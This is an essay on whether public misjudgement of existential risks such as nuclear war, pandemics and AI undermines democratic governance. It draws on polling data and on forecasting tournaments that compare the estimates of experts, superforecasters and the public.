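# Do voters' mistakes about existential risk make democracy bad at governing dangerous technology?

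## The claim and what it would take to prove it

An existential risk is the risk of an event that would end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. Common examples include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governments own some of the technologies involved and regulate others, so some researchers study which kinds of government handle these dangers well. Some writers argue that democracies handle them badly because ordinary voters misjudge the dangers and elected governments follow the voters. The philosophers Porter and Gibbons recently defended a cautious version of this argument in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*.

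### Definitions and the main dangers

The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risk* he applies the term to anything that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. The word "premature" matters because extinction as such cannot be the catastrophe. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out at some point anyway, if only because the universe will run down. The second half of Bostrom's definition covers outcomes that leave survivors, such as an irreversible collapse or an inescapable worldwide tyranny.

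The United States Congress left that second half out when it wrote the term into law in December 2022. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. The definition matters to the argument about democracy because a political reform might lower the odds of extinction while raising the odds of permanent tyranny. Such a reform reduces existential risk under the American definition but may increase it under Bostrom's.

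Global catastrophic risk is a looser term for the risk of a worldwide disaster from which recovery may be possible. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the research, gives two thresholds in use. The first is 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and the second is the death of 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of humanity, so it passes the first threshold but falls well short of the second.

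Most lists of candidate risks agree. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes, and Congress named nearly the same hazards. Researchers know much more about some of these than others. They have a physical record for the natural hazards. Astronomers have traced the paths of 95% of asteroids wider than one kilometre, and ÓhÉigeartaigh reports an estimate of 1 in 120,000 that one will hit the Earth in the coming century. Eruptions as large as Toba's, 74,000 years ago, happen somewhere between once every 60,000 years and once every 6 million years. One group of researchers infers from the long survival of the human genus that the chance of extinction from all natural hazards together is below 1 in 870,000 a year.

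No such record exists for human-made dangers. A large nuclear war could put enough smoke into the upper atmosphere to ruin harvests for years. One team of modellers estimates over 5 billion deaths from a war between Russia and the United States, while another expects far less soot and milder effects. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of a natural pandemic that kills everyone by itself, and an engineered pathogen is the greater worry. Several authors think the direct risk of extinction from climate change is very low, though others reply that scientists have barely studied the worst cases. The AI scenario most directly linked to extinction is losing control of a system that can out-plan humans and does not share their aims.

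The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six. Spread evenly, that is roughly 1 in 550 a year, more than a thousand times the upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes. Almost all of his estimate therefore depends on judgements about human-made dangers, for which there is the least evidence.

### Why intuition ranks these dangers badly

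Analysts often compare hazards by expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Suppose that one hazard kills 40,000 people every year without fail. A second hazard has a 0.1% chance each year of killing 100 million people, and otherwise kills nobody. Its expected loss is

0.001 × 100,000,000 = 100,000 deaths a year,

which is two and a half times that of the first. Yet in 999 years out of 1,000 the second hazard does no harm at all, and about 92% of people who live to 80 would never see it happen. The first hazard is in the news every year.

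The ranking also depends heavily on the yearly chance of the uncertain hazard. At 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500, the two hazards are equally bad, and below that the certain one is worse. To rank them correctly, a person must therefore tell a 1-in-1,000 danger from a 1-in-2,500 danger. Experience helps very little with this, because the chance of going 80 years without a disaster is 92% at the higher risk and 97% at the lower.

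The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) compared the expected yearly deaths from asteroids with those from other causes. Scientific American's *Competing Catastrophes* gives the figures as 91 for asteroids, 2,500 for firearms accidents, 36,000 for earthquakes and 1.2 million for traffic accidents. Nobody has ever observed a year with 91 asteroid deaths. The figure is a long-run average over many years with no deaths and a few with enormous death tolls. According to the charity evaluator GiveWell, NASA had earlier put it at about 150, and scientists have recalculated it as asteroid tracking has progressed.

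Probabilities can also mislead when they are given without the size of the harm. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) calculates that an asteroid wider than 140 metres is more likely to hit the Earth than lightning is to strike a given individual. Few people would guess this. But the asteroid probability is for an impact anywhere on Earth, while the lightning probability is for one person, and an asteroid of that size would leave most of humanity unharmed.

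Expected loss is also a limited measure, especially for extinction. *Uncertainty and Risk at the Catastrophe Threshold* (Boslough 2019) defends expected deaths per year as a workable but flawed measure for asteroid policy. If the survival of the species has infinite value, any probability of extinction above zero produces an infinite expected loss, and no budget is too large. If only the deaths count, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing all 8 billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths a year, well below the hazard that kills 40,000. Expected loss can therefore rank hazards only after someone has decided what counts as a loss.

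### The argument in four premises

The case against democracy needs all of the following to be true:

1. Voters misjudge these dangers.
2. Governments follow voters' judgements.
3. The resulting policy is worse than it could be.
4. Some feasible alternative would do better.

Polls and experiments can help test the first premise if there is a sound benchmark for the answers. Wiener (2016) argues in *The tragedy of the uncommons* that people are likely to misjudge a catastrophe that has never happened, because they judge danger partly by the examples that come to mind and have none to recall. He also argues that the public tends to worry more than experts about familiar hazards and less than experts about rare catastrophes. Surveys can test whether voters err in that direction, which matters because voters who exaggerate a danger push policy the opposite way from voters who overlook it.

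Evidence for the second premise has to come from elections and policymaking. It needs to show whether politicians lose votes when they neglect a danger or gain votes when they prevent a disaster, and whether policy changes after public opinion does or voters pick up their opinions from politicians. If governments mostly ignore what the public thinks about existential risk, neither voters' mistakes nor their good judgement will have much effect.

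Correcting a voter's factual mistakes can also leave their policy opinions unchanged. *The Nature and Origins of Misperceptions*, a review of research on false political beliefs by Flynn, Nyhan and Reifler, describes several experiments with this result. Giving people extensive facts about welfare and health care did not change their policy support on either issue, and correcting their estimates of the number of immigrants did not make them favour immigration. Many people had already taken sides on these heated subjects. Opinions about engineered pathogens may be easier to change, since fewer people hold firm ones.

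Testing the third premise requires a standard for comparison, namely what a well-informed government with the same money and powers would have done. Studies of preparedness and of past near-disasters can supply that standard, and insiders' testimony can to some extent. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy in governments, international bodies, civil society and business. They found widespread doubt that existing policy was adequate. In early 2020 a United Nations official said of pandemics, "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". The sample is small, and the researchers built it through their own contacts. Inadequate policy also does not show that voters are to blame, since weak agencies or rivalry between states could produce the same result.

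Critics of democracy most easily overlook the fourth premise. Every system of government falls short of the ideal, so democracy's shortcomings alone are not a reason to replace it. The case for replacing it needs comparative evidence from the records of democracies and autocracies facing similar dangers, and from trials of new institutions. A proposed alternative must also be achievable, and its supporters must account for the dangers it would add. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes several scholars' warning that fear of extinction could be used to justify pre-emptive war or authoritarian rule. Under Bostrom's definition, permanent worldwide authoritarian rule would itself be an existential catastrophe.

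### Why misperception is hard to establish

Flynn and colleagues define a misperception as a factual belief that is false or contradicts the best available evidence in the public domain. They distinguish misinformed people, who hold a wrong belief, often with confidence, from uninformed people, who have no belief about the answer. The distinction matters for surveys about extinction because a respondent who has never considered the question may still type in a number.

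The definition works well for some hazards. Anyone who thinks there is a 10% chance that an asteroid wider than a kilometre will strike this century is wrong, and astronomers can show why. For AI or engineered pandemics, there is no measured rate to check an estimate against. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives three reasons why we cannot get robust probabilities: some of the events are extremely rare, others have no precedent, and many scenarios involve several dangers that interact. Ord says he aims only to get the order of magnitude right. Physicists' published estimates of the chance that a particle collider in New York would destroy the Earth ran from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 million, a 500-fold range. Experts also disagree widely about the larger human-made dangers.

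Waiting does not settle the matter either. If humanity reaches 2100 unharmed, that will fit both an estimate of one in six and an estimate of one in a thousand, because both make survival the more likely outcome. Betting markets can reveal what people believe about other events, but they fail here because, as Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks*, nobody would bet on extinction when the winner could never collect.

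Researchers can still catch some mistakes. If a person gives extinction from AI a higher probability than extinction from all causes together, at least one of the two answers is wrong, whatever the truth about AI. If the same people give very different answers when a survey asks for odds instead of percentages, their numbers don't reliably show what they believe. Disagreement with experts is weaker evidence, since it shows an error only to the extent that the experts are right.

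### Error, values and salience

Even a clear gap between the public and the experts may have nothing to do with facts. Three voters might back a candidate who opposes spending more on protection against engineered pandemics, each for a different reason. The first makes a factual error, putting the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion when the best evidence points to something far higher. The second accepts the experts' number but has different values, caring more about people who are ill today than about people who may never be born. The third agrees with the experts on the number and its importance, and tells pollsters so, but votes on the price of food. For that voter the issue has low salience, meaning that it carries little weight in the choice of a candidate.

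The first two voters look the same in a poll about spending, and all three look the same on election day, but different things would change their votes. Better information might move the first voter. It would not move the second, who has made no mistake, and a government that overruled such voters would be imposing one view of what matters on people who hold another. The third voter needs a candidate or an event that makes the issue more prominent.

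Legal scholars have argued over the line between error and values for two decades. Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* that mental shortcuts and social pressure inflate public fears, and that experts insulated from politics should make decisions by weighing costs against benefits. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) replied in *Fear of Democracy* that people form beliefs about risk that fit their picture of a good society, so relying on expert analysis would remove both the public's mistakes and its values from the law. Kahan and Slovic (2006) added in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that cultural outlooks shape experts' assessments too.

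Their point applies unevenly to existential risk. A person's view of AI companies may well influence their estimate of the danger from AI, but it is harder to see what outlook a belief about supervolcanoes would express. There is some sign that the public and philosophers really do differ on the value of survival itself. Nathan and Hyams cite research suggesting that people do not regard human extinction as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that leaves survivors. Many philosophers who write about existential risk do, because they give great weight to future generations, but a voter who disagrees with them on this has not made a factual error.

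### What "democracy" covers

Porter and Gibbons use "democracy" for any system with roughly equal and universal suffrage. Actual democracies also have courts, specialised agencies, a free press, and public deliberation in parliaments and elsewhere. The four premises apply differently to these parts. Voters' mistakes act most directly through elections, and have less influence on judges or on civil servants who keep their posts under successive governments. The press could reinforce the mistakes by reporting only visible disasters, or correct them by investigating weak preparations.

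The claim may therefore be true of elections but not of the system around them. Sunstein's proposal is an example, since elected legislatures can delegate decisions to expert agencies without taking away anyone's vote. Congress partly did this in a 2022 law that told the Secretary of Homeland Security to coordinate a government-wide assessment of global catastrophic risk and report on it every ten years.

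The search for asteroids is an older case. Congress set a 2008 deadline for finding 90% of the near-Earth objects at least one kilometre across. The National Research Council concluded that astronomers had found nearly 85% of them by 2010, and that none of those found would threaten the Earth within a century. The search missed its deadline, but it dealt with most of a danger that no living voter had experienced. But this was an easy test, because looking for asteroids doesn't require any industry to give up a profitable activity.

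## How the public ranks the possible causes of human extinction

Polling companies have asked the British and American public about the possible causes of human extinction since at least 2016. Most of their questions ask people to compare causes, which is easier than estimating a probability. The answers are a first test of whether voters misjudge these dangers. Nuclear war comes first in most of the polls, but the ranking of the other causes depends on how the question is worded, and AI's position varies a good deal.

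### Choosing causes from a list

In September 2016 the polling company YouGov published a poll in which British adults could pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Nuclear war was the most common choice at 38%, followed by climate change (31%), a pandemic (27%) and a meteor strike (26%) (YouGov, *Brits agree with Donald Trump*, 2016). Robots or AI got 5% (reported later in YouGov, 2023). Aliens and zombies came last on 2%, and some of the people who picked them were presumably joking or clicking at random. The figure for AI is not much higher, so it is weak evidence of real worry about AI.

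The question set no deadline, and few respondents thought extinction was near. YouGov found that 2% expected humanity to die out within 100 years and another 8% within 500, while 30% thought it never would. Someone who expects humanity to last a very long time can reasonably name an asteroid as the cause. Even at the low estimate of 1 in 120,000 for the coming century, the chance of a large impact would add up to about 8% over a million years if the risk stayed the same each century.

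In April 2023 YouGov asked 1,000 American adult citizens about nine causes separately. For each cause, respondents said how likely it was to end the human race, and those who did not call it impossible then said how concerned they were. The share who were at least somewhat concerned was 66% for both nuclear weapons and world war, 53% for a pandemic, 52% for climate change, 46% for AI, 42% for an act of God, 37% for an asteroid, 31% for a global inability to have children and 25% for an alien invasion.

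These percentages are much higher than the British ones, partly because respondents could express concern about every cause instead of choosing a limited number. One respondent in ten was concerned about all nine. Naming a cause also seems to create some of the concern. Before naming any, YouGov asked about the end of the human race in general, and only 43% were concerned. Anyone worried that nuclear weapons will end humanity ought to be worried that humanity will end, so the general figure should be at least as high as the figure for any single cause. YouGov compares this inconsistency to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it.

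YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) again used a list, asking 1,128 American adult citizens on 14–16 August 2025 to choose up to three causes. Respondents most often chose nuclear war (55%), followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%), a meteor or asteroid (22%), and robots or AI (16%). Fewer chose an extreme volcanic eruption or tsunami (15%), a religious apocalypse (12%), the death of the bees (11%), a solar flare (7%), zombies (3%) or aliens (2%). Five percent gave some other cause, and 10% did not know.

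Similar shares of Democrats (56%) and Republicans (55%) chose nuclear war, but 56% of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. That 44-point gap suggests that political outlook influences the answers, as Kahan, Slovic and colleagues would expect. The gap doesn't show which party is closer to the truth about extinction, because researchers disagree on whether climate change could directly cause it.

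YouGov repeated the question with 1,101 people on 25–27 September 2025 (*The Rapture*, 2025). This time 51% chose nuclear war, 35% climate change, 26% a pandemic and 25% an asteroid. AI fell from 16% to 12%, and from fifth place to seventh. A four-point fall is at the edge of what chance alone could produce in samples of this size. The respondents had also just answered ten questions about God, the Bible and the end of the world, which may have made them more likely to think of a religious apocalypse. The party gap on climate change was as wide as before, at 59% to 11%. A smaller gap on AI disappeared. In August, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats had chosen AI, but in September 9% of each did.

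YouGov draws its respondents from an opt-in panel of people who signed up to take surveys online. It weights their answers to match the population in age, education, past vote and several other traits, but this doesn't correct for traits left out of the weighting, such as how often people use AI. In the April 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. If panel members use AI more than other people do, the polls overstate public concern. The published margins of error, just under four points in both 2025 surveys, do not cover this kind of bias.

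### How the ranking responds to events

The table gives the share of people who chose each of five causes in YouGov's list polls.

| Cause | Britain, 2016 | Britain, January 2022 | Britain, 2023 | US, August 2025 | US, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 38% | 43% | 55% | 55% | 51% |
| Climate change | 31% | 42% | 38% | 34% | 35% |
| Pandemic | 27% | 30% | 29% | 26% | 26% |
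| Meteor or asteroid | 26% | 25% | 20% | 22% | 25% |
| Robots or AI | 5% | 7% | 17% | 16% | 12% |

The table does not show the largest jump, which happened between two of its British columns. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a month after the January survey. When YouGov asked again, the share choosing nuclear war had risen from 43% to 61%, while the shares for other causes had hardly changed. In January 2025 it was still high, at about two-thirds, according to Shawcroft in *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction*. Shawcroft is a vice chair of London CND, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, but the poll was YouGov's own. The poll sampled 2,225 adults, according to Field (2025) in *Likelihood of various human extinction events*.

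The figures may have changed again since then. In 2026, after Iran's war with the United States and Israel began, YouGov found that 53% of Britons thought another world war was likely within five to ten years, 12 percentage points more than in April 2025.

AI's rise in Britain also followed the news. The share of people who chose it rose from 7% to 17% between early 2022 and 2023. During that period, ChatGPT was released and senior AI researchers publicly ranked the danger of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

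COVID-19 had no such effect. YouGov found that the share choosing a pandemic rose only from 27% in 2016 to 30% in January 2022, which is within the margin of error. This fits poorly with Wiener's argument that people judge a danger by the examples that come to mind, since every respondent had just lived through a pandemic. Perhaps people did not take a pandemic that most of humanity survived as evidence that one could kill everybody. The jump in the share choosing nuclear war does not prove that respondents were mistaken, because a war involving a nuclear power probably does raise the risk, and a well-informed person might have changed their answer too.

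### Answers in people's own words

For *British public perception of existential risks* (2024), Elsey and Moss of the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed 1,452 British adults through the online platform Prolific between 31 July and 2 August 2024. Respondents wrote in up to three things they thought most likely to lead to human extinction in the next 100 years, rather than choosing from a list. The researchers sorted the answers into categories with the help of a language model, checked the results by hand and weighted them to match the adult population.

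Climate change came first at 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42% and pandemics at 37%. Cosmic events such as asteroids and solar flares were at 25%, natural disasters at 10% and AI at 9%. But which cause comes first depends on how researchers group the answers, because many people wrote "war" without mentioning nuclear weapons. When Elsey and Moss combined every kind of war and weapon of mass destruction, the total was 75%, compared with 65% for climate change and other environmental problems combined.

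The 25% for cosmic events is the best evidence of misperception in any of these rankings. This question did set a limit of 100 years, and the chance of a large asteroid impact in that time is tiny and well measured. But most respondents filled all three spaces, and someone who thought only nuclear war and pandemics were serious dangers may have added an asteroid just to fill the third.

AI's standing in the different polls can now be compared.

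| Form of the answer | Survey | Share for AI | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of concern | YouGov, US, April 2023 | 46% | Fifth of nine |
| Rating of likelihood | YouGov, US, April 2023 | 44% | Seventh of nine |
| Up to three choices from a list | YouGov, US, August 2025 | 16% | Fifth of eleven |
| Three answers in one's own words | Elsey and Moss, Britain, 2024 | 9% | Just below natural disasters |

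Some of these differences come from the country and the year, but much of the rest comes from the question format. In a rating, the pollster brings up AI and the respondent only has to agree that it is somewhat worrying. On a list, the respondent can choose only three risks, and the options include nuclear war and climate change as well as AI. When the pollster leaves a blank space, the respondent has to think of AI unaided.

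The closest comparison is within Britain, where 17% chose AI from YouGov's list in 2023 and 9% wrote it in when Elsey and Moss surveyed people a year later. Climate change rose from 38% to 58%. Elsey and Moss point out that nearly all their respondents gave three answers, while YouGov's seem to have given about two. That difference would raise the share of most causes, but AI's share fell. They suggest that people may not think of extinction from AI unprompted but find it plausible when it is mentioned. People may also think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, a fear that a pollster's list would ease. The survey cannot separate the two explanations.

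The unprompted figure is probably more useful for predicting votes. A voter who worries about AI only when a pollster mentions it is unlikely to vote against a politician over it. Even the 9% may overstate AI's salience, since the survey had already told people to think about extinction.

Rankings also depend on which catastrophes are listed. Ipsos' *Most Americans are worried about an apocalypse. But different ones* reports that when the company added the collapse of American democracy and of the American economy to its list, many people chose them, and fewer chose climate change or a third world war. About one person in four picked the collapse of democracy. The share choosing none of the options stayed at about one in ten, so people had moved their worry from one catastrophe to another without becoming more worried overall. Anyone who compared the two waves of the poll without knowing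 about the new options might have concluded that Americans had become less worried about the climate.

The wording of the question can also change which threat ranks first. In a survey of several countries for The Elders, a group of former political leaders, 76% of respondents agreed that climate change was a significant threat, a higher share than for any other threat in the survey. People can put climate change first on this question and nuclear war first on YouGov's without contradicting themselves, because a danger can be significant without threatening to end the species.

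Surveys that limit people to three causes, whether chosen from a list or written in, don't measure how likely people think each cause is. A person who puts the chance of extinction from nuclear war at one in two and a person who puts it at one in a million can both name it as the most likely cause. People may also leave out a cause they take seriously because they rank it fourth. The limit can also create differences between groups. Elsey and Moss found that voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, were the most likely to name AI, although the party's manifesto had not raised the subject. These voters were also much less likely to name climate change, and the researchers suspect that this left room for AI among their three answers.

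### Likelihood, concern and priority

People do not always worry about the causes of extinction they think are likely. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 62% of Americans thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. It ranked third of the nine causes for likelihood but sixth for concern, at 42%. Religious belief may explain the difference, since some believers expect the end of the world to be good. AI ranked higher for concern (fifth) than for likelihood (seventh), although the two percentages were nearly the same.

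What people want the government to prepare for is different again. YouGov (2022) asked 1,747 British adults in January 2022 which causes of extinction were most likely, and then whether the government should be developing realistic contingency plans for each one. For the three leading causes the order reversed:

| Cause | Among the most likely | Government should plan for it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 43% | 79% |
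| Climate change | 42% | 81% |
| Pandemic | 30% | 84% |

The gaps in the last column are small, but they are much larger for other causes. Only 16% thought the death of the bees was a likely cause of extinction, but 72% wanted a plan for it. For AI, the figures were 7% and 43%, and by 2023 they had risen to 17% and 64%. COVID-19 barely changed the answers about extinction, but it raised support for pandemic planning by 11 points between 2016 and 2022.

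A voter could sensibly want a pandemic plan first while believing that nuclear war is more likely to end humanity. A pandemic can kill millions of people without threatening the species, and a government can do more to prepare for one than for most other disasters on the list. If an elected government then spent more on pandemics than on preventing nuclear war, it would be following the voter's priorities, and a critic who looked only at the likelihood ranking would be wrong to blame the spending on a misperception of the risks.

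Support for planning is also weaker when people have to weigh it against other priorities. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed 185 Americans for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, and 62.7% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". When another 251 Americans ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

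People disagreed sharply about where to rank extinction, which the average doesn't show. Coleman and colleagues report a standard deviation of 2.73 places for extinction, the widest spread of the eight issues. Random rankings would have given about 2.29. The higher figure means that answers bunched towards the two ends, with some people putting extinction at or near the top and more putting it at or near the bottom. These were small online samples, so the exact shares may not hold for the country. Still, the result is more consistent with a public that disagrees about how much extinction matters than with one that shares a lukewarm view of it.

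### People who expect the end of the world

Some people answer all these questions with a settled belief about how the world will end. Billet, White and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire on such beliefs for *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, using six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada. They then gave it to 1,409 American adults, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. Almost a third expected the world to end within their lifetime. *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (Felton, 2026) gives the share as 28.9%.

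In an interview in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Billet explained that only some of this third of respondents meant human extinction. Others meant the collapse of civilisation or its transformation, sometimes into a utopia. Polls with narrower questions have found lower shares. In September 2025, 14% of Americans told YouGov that the end of the world predicted in the Book of Revelation would happen in their lifetime. In Britain in January 2022, 9% thought an extinction event was likely in their lifetime. Billet and colleagues recruited people to cover six religious groups, so the overall share in their sample may differ from the share in the country.

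The questionnaire measures five dimensions of belief: how close the end is, whether humans will cause it, whether a divine or supernatural force will, how much personal control the participant has over it, and whether it will be good or bad. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to read about one type of global risk (economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological). Participants rated how severe the risk was, how far they could tolerate it, and whether they would support extreme action against it.

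*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that Billet and colleagues found that people who thought the end of the world was close saw the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme action to prevent them. People who thought humans would cause the end also took the risks more seriously. Support for extreme action was lower among those who expected a divine force to bring about the end, a belief that was strongest among evangelical Protestants and Muslims. People who expected the end to be good tolerated more risk but also supported more extreme action, which the researchers found puzzling. On personal control, Billet told DW that people who believe they have a role to play, and expect a utopia afterwards, can tolerate threats that distress others.

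The patterns remained after the researchers controlled for conservatism, religious fundamentalism, neuroticism and a general tendency to believe in conspiracies. They are still correlations, because the researchers randomly assigned which risk people read about, not their beliefs about the end of the world. The study therefore cannot show that changing those beliefs would change the policies people support.

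Supporting extreme action is also different from supporting good policy. According to Felton, the three options were spending 10% of American GDP on the risk, imposing martial law, and completely overthrowing the government and social order. Only the first resembles an ordinary programme of prevention. A voter who takes these dangers very seriously may therefore be willing to give up democratic government to avoid them.

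## Public and expert forecasts of the same catastrophes

To find out whether the public overestimates a danger, researchers have to ask the public and experts for the probability of the same event by the same date, not just for a ranking of dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better forecasts, has done this in two large projects, a 2022 tournament on existential risks and a panel survey about AI that began in 2025. In the tournament, the public's median forecast of extinction from AI was close to the AI experts', while its median forecast of extinction from nuclear weapons was well above the nuclear experts'. But the experts disagree so much that their forecasts are an uncertain standard for judging the public's.

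### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate forecasts, mostly about events no more than two years away. The experts included specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and existential risk in general. Ezra Karger, an economist and one of the organisers, says in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024) that many people were citing Toby Ord's estimates, although these were one person's judgement. Karger knew of no earlier attempt to ask a large group of specialists systematically about all the major risks at once.

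The organisers spent about six months writing definitions. They counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and as extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive.

Participants first gave their forecasts privately. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and revised their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that experts and superforecasters could argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Teammates voted on who had given the most useful explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

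Nobody can reward a forecaster for being right about extinction in 2100, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and scored higher the closer they came. This method encourages accuracy only if careful thinkers tend to arrive at similar answers.

The organisers also surveyed about 480 college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States. The graduates answered alone, without months of research and debate, and they were better educated than the electorate as a whole. The table gives the median forecasts of extinction by 2100.

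| Cause of extinction | Graduates | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 2% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| All causes | 5% | 6% | 1% |

The experts in the AI row are 29 AI specialists, those in the nuclear row are 13 nuclear specialists, and the last row combines experts from every field. One or two unusual answers can shift the median of 13 people. Still, the graduates' 2% for nuclear extinction is higher than every expert group's figure, including the medians of 0.19% from 44 experts in other fields and 0.7% from 14 general researchers on existential risk.

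### Where the public and the experts differ

On AI and on extinction from all causes, the graduates' medians fall between the superforecasters' and the experts', and closer to the experts'. The graduates underestimated the chance of extinction from AI by a third if the AI experts are right, and overestimated it fivefold if the superforecasters are right. Neither comparison supports the idea that the public thinks extinction is too unlikely to worry about.

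The graduates' median forecast for extinction from nuclear weapons was almost four times the nuclear experts' and 27 times the superforecasters'. The groups differed much less on the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, which the graduates put at 10%, the nuclear experts at 8% and the superforecasters at 4%. Most of the gap therefore comes from different expectations about what would happen after a catastrophe began. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median gives a rough estimate of how often it expected such a catastrophe to kill nearly everyone: 1 in 5 for the graduates, about 1 in 15 for the nuclear experts and 1 in 54 for the superforecasters.

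Tournament participants argued that some people would survive because a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere and nobody is likely to target remote Pacific islands or the Arctic tundra. They disagreed about the severity of nuclear winter, the cooling caused by smoke from burning cities. The graduates may not have thought about how hard it is to kill everybody. If so, their mistake has limited consequences for policy, because a war that kills 800 million people is worth preventing even if humanity survives it.

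The graduates also expected disaster much sooner. They gave extinction from nuclear weapons a 1% chance by 2030, which was 50 times the nuclear experts' median and 1,000 times the superforecasters'. They put the chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people in a single event by 2030 at 7%, and the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by then at 4%. These medians imply, implausibly, that more than half of the nuclear attacks that killed over 1,000 people would lead to some 800 million deaths. The superforecasters' medians imply that about one in eight would.

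Some of these figures may be high because people were asked for percentages. The graduates' estimates of extinction were far lower when the organisers asked for odds instead and gave examples of rare events. The figures for nuclear extinction are therefore better evidence that people struggle to express small probabilities than that they firmly believe doom is imminent.

The groups also rank the dangers differently. Both the experts and the superforecasters thought extinction from AI was about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons, while the graduates thought the two were equally likely. For catastrophes, however, the superforecasters considered nuclear weapons the likelier cause, at 4% against 2.13% for AI. The AI experts put an AI catastrophe at 12% and the nuclear experts put a nuclear one at 8%, though each group was judging its own field. There is therefore no single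 expert ranking of catastrophes to compare with the public's.

The two groups' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI differed eightfold, but they largely agreed on which risk should get the most resources. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with the institute, the organisers asked participants before and after the tournament how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world that was not yet spending anything on prevention. Both groups gave AI the largest share every time, except that the superforecasters put nuclear risk first for the $50 billion when asked afterwards.

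Beyond this century, the graduates were more pessimistic than both other groups. Williams, who wrote up the tournament's broader questions, reports that their median year for human extinction was 2500, compared with 6261 for the experts and 15,000 for the superforecasters. The graduates also expected only 9 billion more people to be born, which doesn't fit their extinction date. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, humanity would reach that number in the early 2090s, four centuries before 2500. The graduates' birth forecast was about seven times too low for their extinction date, while the other groups' forecasts were three to four times too low for theirs.

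The dates also show how each group expects the danger to change. If the experts' 6% risk by 2100 continued at the same yearly rate, the chance of extinction would reach 50% around 2900. They gave a much later date, which suggests that they expect the danger to fall if humanity gets through the next century or so. The graduates' 5% would reach 50% around 3080 at a constant rate, so their date of 2500 implies that they expect the danger to grow. This is only a rough inference from separate medians, and some graduates may have pictured one disaster and written down its date. But the difference matters for long-term policy, because prevention now is worth more if the present danger is temporary.

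### Forecasts of harm from AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's second project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public about AI over three years, according to *Introducing LEAP*. The experts come from several professions, not just AI research. *Wave 2* (2025) covers 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks, alongside 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

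The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute again asked about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, but this time under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is merely a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for the experts:

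| Catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if progress is rapid. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI in that scenario, but only about 30% if progress is slow. A voter who ranks AI below other dangers could therefore agree with the experts about the risks under slow progress and expect progress to be slow.

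Many members of the public seem to expect slower AI progress than experts do. In April and May 2026, in the eighth wave of its survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median answers of 2028 for the superforecasters, 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public.

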